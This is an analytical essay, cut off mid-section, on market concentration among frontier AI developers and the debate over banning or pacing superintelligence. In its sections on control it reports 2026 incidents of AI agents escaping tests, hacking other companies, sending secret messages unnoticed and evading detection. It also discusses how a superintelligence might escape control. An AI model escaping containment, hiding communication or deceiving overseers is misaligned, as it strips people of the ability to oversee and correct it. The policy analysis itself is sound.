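# Concentration of power among AI developers and the case for and against restraint in building general AI

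## Who develops general AI and how concentrated the field is

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Several leading companies say their goal is to build it. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) define it more strictly as AI that can perform any cognitive task humans can. Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

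Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts those numbers using vast amounts of data. Training and running a model both require compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Most frontier developers keep their best models' weights private and sell access to the models over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify.

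Arguments about AI developers often use two terms from economics, externality and moral hazard. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss and cannot fully observe one's conduct. A driver who rents a car with full damage cover will squeeze it into a parking space they would avoid in their own car, because the rental company pays for any scratch and did not see how it happened. If the company could watch its drivers, it could charge careless ones more, which would remove most of the problem. Much of the dispute about AI developers is over whether they are in the same position as the driver, with the public bearing part of the loss and unable to fully observe what they do.

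### The supply chain

An AI product depends on four layers of industry: chips, cloud computing, models and applications.

Nvidia, an American company, leads the design of AI chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes them, along with chips for Nvidia's rival AMD. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that in February 2024 Nvidia held 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips on which most developers train their models. Nvidia's position rests partly on its software. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US competition and consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, notes that Nvidia's programming platform works only with Nvidia chips and that, by the company's count, some four million developers were using it in 2023. Google, Amazon and Microsoft now design AI chips of their own. Epoch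 AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs and capabilities of AI, estimates that Google's chips have made it the world's largest owner of AI compute. Four or five customers bring in about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to company disclosures that Epoch AI collected.

The biggest buyers fill data centres with these chips and use the capacity or rent it out. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent.

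Five American AI model developers have the most resources: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), Meta Superintelligence Labs, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, founded by Elon Musk). Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek come next, and they publish the weights of many of their models. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. SpaceX has also recently begun renting data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, so developers often rent from their competitors.

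Applications are the easiest layer to enter, since a firm can build a product on another company's model instead of training its own. But the same companies operate here too. OpenAI serves around a billion users directly, and the big cloud companies build their own and their partners' models into products that people already have.

### Why the field concentrates

Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into a large fixed sum to train a model, a smaller fixed sum to adapt it to each field of use, and a low cost for each answer. If training costs *F*, *n* people use the model and serving each of them costs *v*, the average cost per user is *F*/*n* + *v*. This average falls as the number of users grows, which economists call an economy of scale. For a model that costs $5 billion to train, training costs come to $5 per user for a developer with a billion users and $500 per user for one with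 ten million.

Training costs have climbed fast. Korinek and Vipra give an estimate of $130 million for the compute behind Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in remarks quoted by FTC staff that then-current models cost close to $1 billion, and that he expected $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. An executive's forecast is weaker evidence than a budget. The whole research programme is also probably a better measure of a developer's fixed cost than a single training run, since Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

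OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure. In 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users. If that split holds, a rival that matched its $25 billion of research spending with half as many users would spend 50 percent more per user, and one with a tenth as many would spend five and a half times as much. This advantage is large, but smaller than the phrase "high fixed costs, low variable costs" suggests, because serving users now takes about half the compute. If that share keeps growing, size will matter less.

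Developers also benefit from economies of scope, because they can pay for a model once and sell it in hundreds of markets. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), an earlier draft of the same analysis, gives the example of one language model that can plan holidays and check computer code with only minor changes.

Revenue, compute and talent reinforce one another. Researchers prefer employers with enough compute to work on the best models, and better models bring in revenue and investment, which developers use to buy more compute. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Fast growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute at a faster rate than the world as a whole.

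Much of the early money came from cloud providers. By January 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. FTC staff obtained the contracts and reported that the investors received equity, a share of revenue, access to confidential technical and financial information, and consultation and exclusivity rights that varied by deal. All three investors also build their own models. The developers had to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud, which the staff call circular spending. The staff were concerned that such terms make it expensive for a developer to change cloud providers and could leave other developers short of chips and engineers.

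The report stopped well short of finding that anyone had broken the law, and the documents it draws on end in September 2024. Britain's competition regulator looked into the Amazon and Google deals and closed both cases. The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) calls the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain. OpenAI's use of Oracle and CoreWeave also suggests that it now depends less on Microsoft.

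In 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead, Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most advanced models to be highly concentrated. By November 2024 they described competition as fierce. Sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4, xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, and OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 percent in under 20 months. They compared the market to Bertrand competition, in which rivals undercut one another until the price covers only the cost of serving one more customer.

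Korinek and Vipra still saw a tendency towards concentration in the cost structure, which is consistent with such low prices. Those prices cannot pay for training, so a developer needs patient investors or a rich parent company to keep competing. Korinek and Vipra called the market contestable for anyone willing to spend enough, but the amount required is now many times what it was when xAI entered.

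### How concentrated it is

The usual measure of market concentration in competition policy is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000. Under the US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

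Nobody publishes reliable market shares for frontier AI, but Epoch AI's estimates of compute use at the end of 2025 allow a rough calculation. The estimates use the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, as their unit.

| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
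| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

An index of about 2,200 is above the American threshold and is roughly what a market of four or five equal firms would have. The inputs are uncertain (Google DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million), but defining the market is a larger problem. The five developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If so, they would contribute at most about 550 points to an index that covered all of it.

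Measured concentration also depends on which companies count as separate firms. Korinek and Vipra reproduce figures showing that, at the end of 2023, ChatGPT took 39 percent of spending on generative AI and Microsoft's products took 30 percent. Counted as two firms, they add 2,421 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but both ran on OpenAI's models, and counting them as one supplier raises that to 4,761. Open-weight models hardly register in revenue-based measures because people can download them for free.

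Capability scores give a different impression from compute. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines many tests into one Intelligence Index. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one point of the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored within three. Both cost roughly a third as much per task as Claude Fable 5. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place at 53, with Meta's best model at 48, according to results reposted by the newsletter The Code. In November, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 had put OpenAI in second place. Such small gaps depend on the choice of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol trailed Claude Fable 5 by one point in July, but by three after the firm revised its index.

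Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, or 8 points on its capability index. The closed frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two figures probably differ because scores jump when new models are released. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier with 153.5, and within days OpenAI released a model that scored 159.4. The four-month lag is therefore the time since a closed model passed the open model's score, often by a margin.

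The gap between open-weight models and the strongest closed ones also varies by skill. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks in mid-2026, down from a range of six to ten. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Although the cyber gap has narrowed, the overall gap has widened slightly from about three months in October 2025. The field is more concentrated by country. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. All these comparisons leave out any stronger models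 that developers have not released.

A few companies that spend very heavily sell AI products that are close substitutes, and cheaper or free versions of most of them appear within months. That is fairly good for customers, but less reassuring for anyone worried about who decides when a new capability is first created, because only a handful of companies are ever able to make that decision.

### Market share and power over society

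Power is concentrated when a few people make decisions that affect many others, who have little chance to contest them. Market share is a poor guide to this. A company with a tenth of the market could release a model that helps criminals everywhere, harming its competitors' customers as well as its own. A dominant seller may have less power than its share suggests if its customers can leave quickly and the country it operates in enforces its laws. Market share could become a better guide later. Korinek and Vipra argue that if general AI arrives, a scenario they call speculative, the market for models would be the entire economy, and concentration in it would probably bring political and social power on an unprecedented scale.

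Two panels of experts have ranked this danger against others. Both used the Delphi method, in which researchers question a panel over several rounds and use the earlier answers to shape the later ones. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts saw their peers' anonymous answers and could revise their own. The list had 24 risks, and each expert rated only the ones they had relevant knowledge of. Power centralisation came fourth for severity over the next five years, scoring 3.47 out of 5, just behind dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks, which all scored 3.49. When all the experts picked their top three concerns, 23.5 percent chose power centralisation, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

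The panel estimated an 18 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome from power centralisation by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are, and an 11 percent chance if they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. For competitive dynamics, meaning developers or states racing one another, the estimate fell from 17 percent to 7 percent with the same measures. The experts apparently expect these measures to reduce the risk from power centralisation less than the risk from racing. One panellist called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the organisations that build AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits.

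These percentages are less informative than the ranking. "Catastrophic" covered outcomes as different as a million deaths, global democratic collapse and a financial loss of $100 billion, which is only two years of OpenAI's current spending on compute. The category also combined concentrated power with the unfair distribution of benefits, which is a different complaint. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers, and the panel disagreed widely about the worst outcomes.

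*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller study, a policy Delphi, which maps disagreement instead of seeking consensus. The researchers invited 203 specialists in European AI policy in 2024, and 29 took part over two rounds: academics, think-tank and NGO staff, EU policymakers and a very few people from industry. Of the 22 who answered the first round, 12 (55 percent) named concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies, more than named any other risk. Disinformation followed at 46 percent. The same share, 55 percent, called the concentration of power in the largest American AI companies the most pressing gap in the EU's approach. These numbers are small, but it is notable that this panel also put power near the top, because its make-up was very different from the larger study's and it answered a different question more than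 a year earlier.

There are four competing positions on what to do. Supporters of prohibition hold that nobody should build superintelligence until developers meet stated conditions, such as showing that they can control it. Supporters of pacing would let development continue but slow the growth of capabilities by agreement, so that safety work can keep up. Supporters of full speed hold that delay is itself harmful because it postpones the benefits and lets rivals who do not slow down take the lead. Supporters of wider distribution see the small number of developers as the main danger, and want open-weight models, antitrust enforcement and public investment to spread the technology more widely.

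## The case for not building superintelligence for now

Most supporters of prohibition would leave today's AI in use. Their argument against building superintelligence for now runs:

1. Nobody has a method that reliably controls an AI system much more capable than its makers.
2. If such a system escaped control, people might never regain it.
3. The companies trying to build it would expose everyone to this danger, and they do not have the consent of the people they would expose.
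4. Developers should therefore wait for proof of safety and public agreement, and the law should make them wait.

### From a pause letter to proposed bans

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. It asked developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,000 experts signed, including Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. No leading developer paused, and no government forced one to. Elon Musk, who also signed, launched xAI four months later, and within two years many developers had passed GPT-4. The letter's threshold looks too low in hindsight, since anyone can now download much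 stronger models and none has caused a catastrophe. But the letter also asked developers to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which would have been useful anyway.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists early signatories including Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures.

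The institute also published a poll in which 64 percent agreed with the statement's position, 5 percent supported the status quo, and 31 percent chose neither, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A campaign's own poll deserves some skepticism, and few respondents are likely to have thought much about what they would lose under a ban. Even so, wording alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

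A month before the statement, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone, which is a much stronger claim than the statement makes. They want an international halt. In *Import AI 421*, Clark describes a paper by researchers at their institute on the technical tools a halt would need.

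By September 2026, there were bills to ban superintelligence in both the United States and Britain (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The American bill, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Companies that break the ban would face dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison, roughly the existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. In November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) covered further calls for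 a halt after Meta's chief warned that superintelligence was arriving.

The 2025 statement's signatories would lift the ban once its two conditions are met, but Sanders and Casar describe the ban in their bill as permanent.

### Can anyone control it?

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters until its behaviour scores well with human or automated graders, so they do not write its goals directly. Graders can only reward what they can judge, so once a model's work is beyond them, training may favour work that looks good over work that is good. A model can also score well for reasons its trainers never intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike natural selection, developers can test a model, look inside it and retrain it.

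The best evidence for the first premise comes from inside the industry. Evan Hubinger leads the Anthropic team that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on the goals and values people intend, so he is among the people best placed to judge the company's progress. In a post reproduced in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic has no plan so far for aligning a superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to find one.

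Supporters also point to incidents in the summer of 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes how models at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of internal tests and hacked other companies. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, adds that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* says that agents tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them. Anthropic's September review of its own incidents is less alarming. The company's models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfigured test had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged them reckless but found no attempt at concealment.

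These cases show that developers cannot reliably contain the models they already have, which are well short of superintelligence. In these cases, people also noticed the failures, stopped the systems and tightened their tests. The first premise is therefore well supported as a description of the present, but that does not mean nobody will find a method. The lack of a method today falls well short of justifying Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of extinction.

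### Could people undo a failure?

A company can recall a faulty car, but it could not easily recall an AI system that had copied itself onto other people's computers, earned money to rent more, and understood its makers' countermeasures better than they did. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but the first full test takes place where nobody can reach the probe to repair it. Similarly, the first full test of a superintelligence comes the first time it could win if it resisted.

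Many AI researchers instead expect failures to grow gradually, as capabilities do, so that people can survive each generation's mistakes and learn from them. The 2026 break-ins fit that pattern. Others reply that a weak model has a strong incentive to behave well while its makers can still correct it, so its good record may reveal little about what it would do later. No current evidence settles the disagreement, because it is about systems that do not exist yet.

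The second premise requires only that a failure *could* be irreversible, which is hard to deny. Supporters of waiting can therefore argue that a society can still build superintelligence later but cannot undo a loss of control. Waiting also does irreversible harm, because people will die of diseases that better AI might have cured, and supporters of full speed make this their main argument.

### What a 10 percent estimate can show

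Hubinger wrote his post in reply to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Hubinger agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, but he judged the risk from current models to be low.

An estimate of the risk from superintelligence is a personal degree of belief. An insurer can estimate the risk of house fires from records of millions of houses, but there are no past superintelligences whose failures we could count. Small changes in a question can also change the answers a lot. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 percent.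 They asked another group how likely it was that people's *inability to control* AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 percent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Respondents apparently did not have precise probabilities in mind before they were asked.

The estimate also combines two separate questions. If superintelligence is the only route to extinction considered, then

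P(extinction) = P(someone builds it) × P(extinction, if someone builds it).

If someone estimates a 10 percent overall chance that superintelligence causes extinction, and a 50 percent chance that it is built within the decade, they must believe that building it carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. If they instead think there is a 90 percent chance that it is built, the implied risk is about 11 percent. The case for prohibition depends on the risk if superintelligence is built, which can't be calculated from the overall estimate alone.

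There is some selection too, since people who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in alignment. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes the theory, held by sceptics, that companies advertise the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. That theory explains Hubinger's post poorly, because a company preparing to sell shares to the public gains little when its head of alignment science announces that it has no plan. The most reasonable use of his figure is to rule out the idea that outsiders made up the danger, as it is too rough to show whether the risk is 3 percent or 30 percent.

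### Why supporters want a law

According to Sanders's office, Meta once promised to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" if they could no longer operate their systems safely. Anthropic made a similar pledge in 2023 to halt development if it could not control the risks, but has since removed it, The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports.

Coxon's explanation is competition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon thinks the companies' safety work is inadequate to the pressure on it, though he does not call it fake. He thinks researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He also objects to private companies making this decision alone.

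A month later, Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) asked staff who share these worries to quit. He argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes comes second to making the next model easier to ship. He does not expect enough government regulation in time, and he rejects the claim that each company must win the race because only it would act morally. He suggests that people join efforts such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. According to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), LawZero has CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments.

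The obvious worry is that the most careful people would leave the companies to the least careful. Bengio concedes that staff at the companies have information and resources that outsiders lack. Whether his advice is good depends on how much a safety researcher can change from inside, which probably varies a lot by company and job. Resignations at least inform the public, as Coxon's did. Bengio weakens his case when he writes that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, that would rule out waiting too, because a world without advanced AI also faces some risk of pandemics and nuclear war.

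### The consent argument

The third premise holds even if the risk is modest. Suppose the chance of catastrophe were one in a thousand and the expected benefits were far larger than the expected harm. A doctor who secretly gave a patient an injection with those odds would wrong the patient even if it worked. By the same reasoning, a company that risks everyone's life wrongs them unless they, or someone entitled to decide for them, have agreed. The Future of Life Institute makes this complaint when it says companies are pursuing the technology without "broad public consent".

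People impose small risks on one another without asking, as drivers do on pedestrians. Most of us accept the risk from driving because it is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and elected legislatures set speed limits and punish dangerous driving. AI companies can also point to widespread benefits, but some of their own staff think the risk is large, and the companies mostly set their own limits. A customer who uses ChatGPT for help with an email has not consented to the creation of superintelligence, and people who never use the product would be exposed to the same risk.

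Medicine has the strictest rules on consent. Before a drug trial, an ethics committee reviews the plan, and each participant hears the risks, agrees to them and may leave at any time. Building a superintelligence would be like running a trial on eight billion people, none of whom could leave. But American rules do allow some trials of emergency treatments on unconscious patients, who cannot consent. The researchers must first consult the community and publish their plans, so a public process partly replaces individual consent.

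Nuclear power is a closer comparison. A public regulator, rather than each neighbour, approves a reactor before it runs, after examining the design and holding hearings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission works to a benchmark of at most one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor's core suffers serious damage. Hubinger's 10 percent over a decade, if spread evenly, is about 1 percent a year, a hundred times as high, for a vastly worse outcome. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the nuclear figure comes from data on how often pumps and valves fail and his comes from judgement. The difference in procedure is clearer, since a reactor's owner has to satisfy a regulator before switching it on. Sanders and Casar want something similar for advanced AI, with companies submitting plans before development and obtaining approval before release. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed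 by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar says that companies setting their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry".

The consent argument faces a real difficulty, at least within America, because a defender of the companies could answer that the public has already consented through its government. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States would keep its lead. But leaving an activity legal is weaker than approving it, and no legislature has voted to approve a plan to build superintelligence. Even if one had, Americans could not consent on behalf of people in other countries.

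Patients who might benefit from faster progress have not agreed to a ban either, so the consent argument supports public control better than it supports prohibition. It shows that companies should not make the decision, but not what a properly informed public should decide. A government that licensed superintelligence after a fair and open process would have answered the consent argument, at least for its own citizens. Anyone who still objected would have to rely on the first two premises.

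### Could a ban define its target?

The most practical objection is that legislators cannot define what they are banning. Sanders and Casar's bill covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. AI that only matches people is general AI, so the bill would forbid what several companies openly aim to build, and at a much earlier stage than its title suggests. It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has such traits. The objection is right if the bill bans any AI capable of deception,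 since Bengio describes current agents that lie and evade detection.

Better drafting would fix part of this. A law could set a threshold for each dangerous ability and let a regulator test for it, much as drug regulators judge safety without a definition that settles every case. It could also use compute as a warning sign, as the European Union's AI Act does by presuming that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risks. But compute limits go out of date as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within three years to cover systems with the same capability.

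Nobody knows in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence, and a test afterwards may come too late. An effective ban must therefore stop development well short of superintelligence, and its supporters have to justify forbidding some systems that would have been harmless. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach."

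### Stored-up computing power

A pause could make later progress more sudden. If companies kept buying chips while the law stopped them from training stronger models, they would have far more compute at the end of the pause than at the start, which researchers often call a compute overhang. Suppose a developer's compute triples each year and the pause lasts two years. Without the pause, the developer might have trained models with one, three and then nine times today's compute, with a year to study each. After the pause, it could jump from one to nine times and skip the intermediate model that might have revealed a problem.

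Tripling is a plausible assumption, since by OpenAI's own figures its data-centre capacity, measured in electrical power, roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. But companies buy chips partly because they expect to train better models, and a ban would remove some of that demand. A law could limit the hardware too. Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March 2026, which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. A regulator could also lift the ban in stages, approving a threefold increase and waiting for the results before allowing the next.

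These answers work if a ban ends in an orderly way. The objection is strongest against a short pause with a fixed end date, such as the one proposed in 2023, because companies would have good reason to stockpile for its end. A prohibition tied to conditions gives them less reason to stockpile, but it could still collapse, for example if a new government repealed it or a rival state broke an agreement. Developers would then rush to train with everything they had, leaving little time for safety tests.

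### The benefits of building it

Superintelligence might cure diseases and make the world much richer, and a permanent ban would give that up. Supporters of the 2025 statement can reply that they are not asking for one. They also expect narrower AI tools to deliver many of the same benefits, and Casar says he is excited about "medical breakthroughs" from systems the bill would not restrict. It is uncertain how much these tools can achieve. Some of the largest promised gains depend on AI doing general research faster than people can, which is close to what the bill forbids.

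A conditional ban could also last indefinitely. The statement does not specify who decides that scientists agree, or how much support counts as strong. A few determined dissenters might block consensus for decades, and some of the evidence they asked for might be impossible to gather without building the system. Bengio's work on safe designs is one attempt to address this problem by giving scientists something to examine before anyone builds a superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's bill is weaker than the statement on this point because it provides no way for a successful safety case to lead to permission.

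### Was restraint dismissed too quickly?

Many people who accept the danger still think a ban is hopeless, because the technology is too valuable and somebody else will build it. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, challenged this view in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), months before the pause letter. She observed that people who feared AI might kill everyone had put great effort into making it safe and hardly any into delaying it. In her view, they had mostly assumed, without investigating, that slowing down was impossible.

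Grace lists technologies that societies have held back despite their value, including nuclear power, human cloning, genetically modified food and large areas of medical research. Some of her examples also show that restraint can do harm. She says that American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. But this strengthens her point that societies can refuse a valuable technology, sometimes for bad reasons.

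She also questions the idea that a race forces everyone to compete. Winning an ordinary arms race protects the winner, but winning this one gains very little if the winner's AI is about as likely to kill everyone as the loser's. Each side would then do better to persuade the other of the danger than to overtake it. The argument is weaker if one side is much more careful, or if the danger is small and the prize is large.

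Her historical examples undermine the confident claim that nobody ever gives up a profitable technology. The failure of the 2023 letter is weak evidence for that claim, since the letter asked companies to stop voluntarily and no government tried to make them. But her examples do not show that restraint would work with AI. Human cloning never had several of the world's richest companies behind it, and nuclear power plants are much easier to find than computer code.

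## The case for building more slowly, by agreement

Supporters of pacing share the fear that people could lose control of AI, but they doubt the world will forgo such a valuable technology. They want general AI to arrive slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and they think competitors will slow down only if they do so together. The best-known supporter is Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, also builds some of the world's most capable models.

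### "Others will build it anyway"

People who think AI could be catastrophic need a good reason to build it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the reason that led him to found Anthropic. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on developers' decisions: how carefully they train a model, how thoroughly they test it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Many organisations can build powerful AI, so a careful company that stays out only leaves these decisions to others. Some of those others could be authoritarian powers, as Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

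Any of the five leading American developers can truthfully say that the other four would carry on if it stopped, which is a strong argument against one company quitting alone. But the other four carry on partly because they reason the same way, so the argument doesn't apply to a law that stops all five at once, and a supporter of prohibition could accept nearly all of it.

It also justifies very little by itself, since a company could defend almost any conduct as slightly better than a rival's. Amodei must therefore also claim that a careful company improves how other companies behave.

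### The race to the top

Amodei calls this the "race to the top". If Anthropic publishes a safety technique, competitors can adopt it. If it publishes a detailed analysis of its risks, legislators and the public can oversee the whole industry better. If its practices attract the best researchers, competitors have to match those practices or lose staff.

His most detailed example is hiring. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media. Nobody has to order these changes, so he compares them to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

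The mechanism is plausible, because top researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. It should work best for practices that job candidates can see, such as publishing a safety policy, rather than ones they can't, such as whether a company cut a week from the testing of its last model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead competitors about how much it matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good. The evidence so far is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence.

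Amodei admits a "real tension" in the race-to-the-top strategy. A company has more influence on others' standards when it leads, but its lead also speeds up the field. He adds that the strategy still works from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues from this that a company does not need to push the frontier forward to set an example. He also considers the standards at Anthropic's "top" to be "woefully inadequate", too low to justify drawing competitors into a race for superintelligence along with a race for safety.

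Whether the bargain is good depends on how much extra influence the leader gains and how much it shortens the time left for safety work. Amodei doesn't estimate either. He says Anthropic's record supports the strategy, because the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the record is mixed, and that circumstances sometimes forced Anthropic to act as it did.

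### The employees' request

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that society might need more time, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development".

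The signatories included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

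The request would give governments and companies a way to slow down later without committing them to do so. That probably helps explain why senior people from competing companies signed it, and it makes their signatures weak evidence of support for an actual slowdown. The signatures are better evidence about the danger, because the signatories see AI taking over parts of AI research and endorsed the claim that they could lose control of it.

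### Why now and not in 2023

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the statement and called for the slowdown itself. He gave two reasons.

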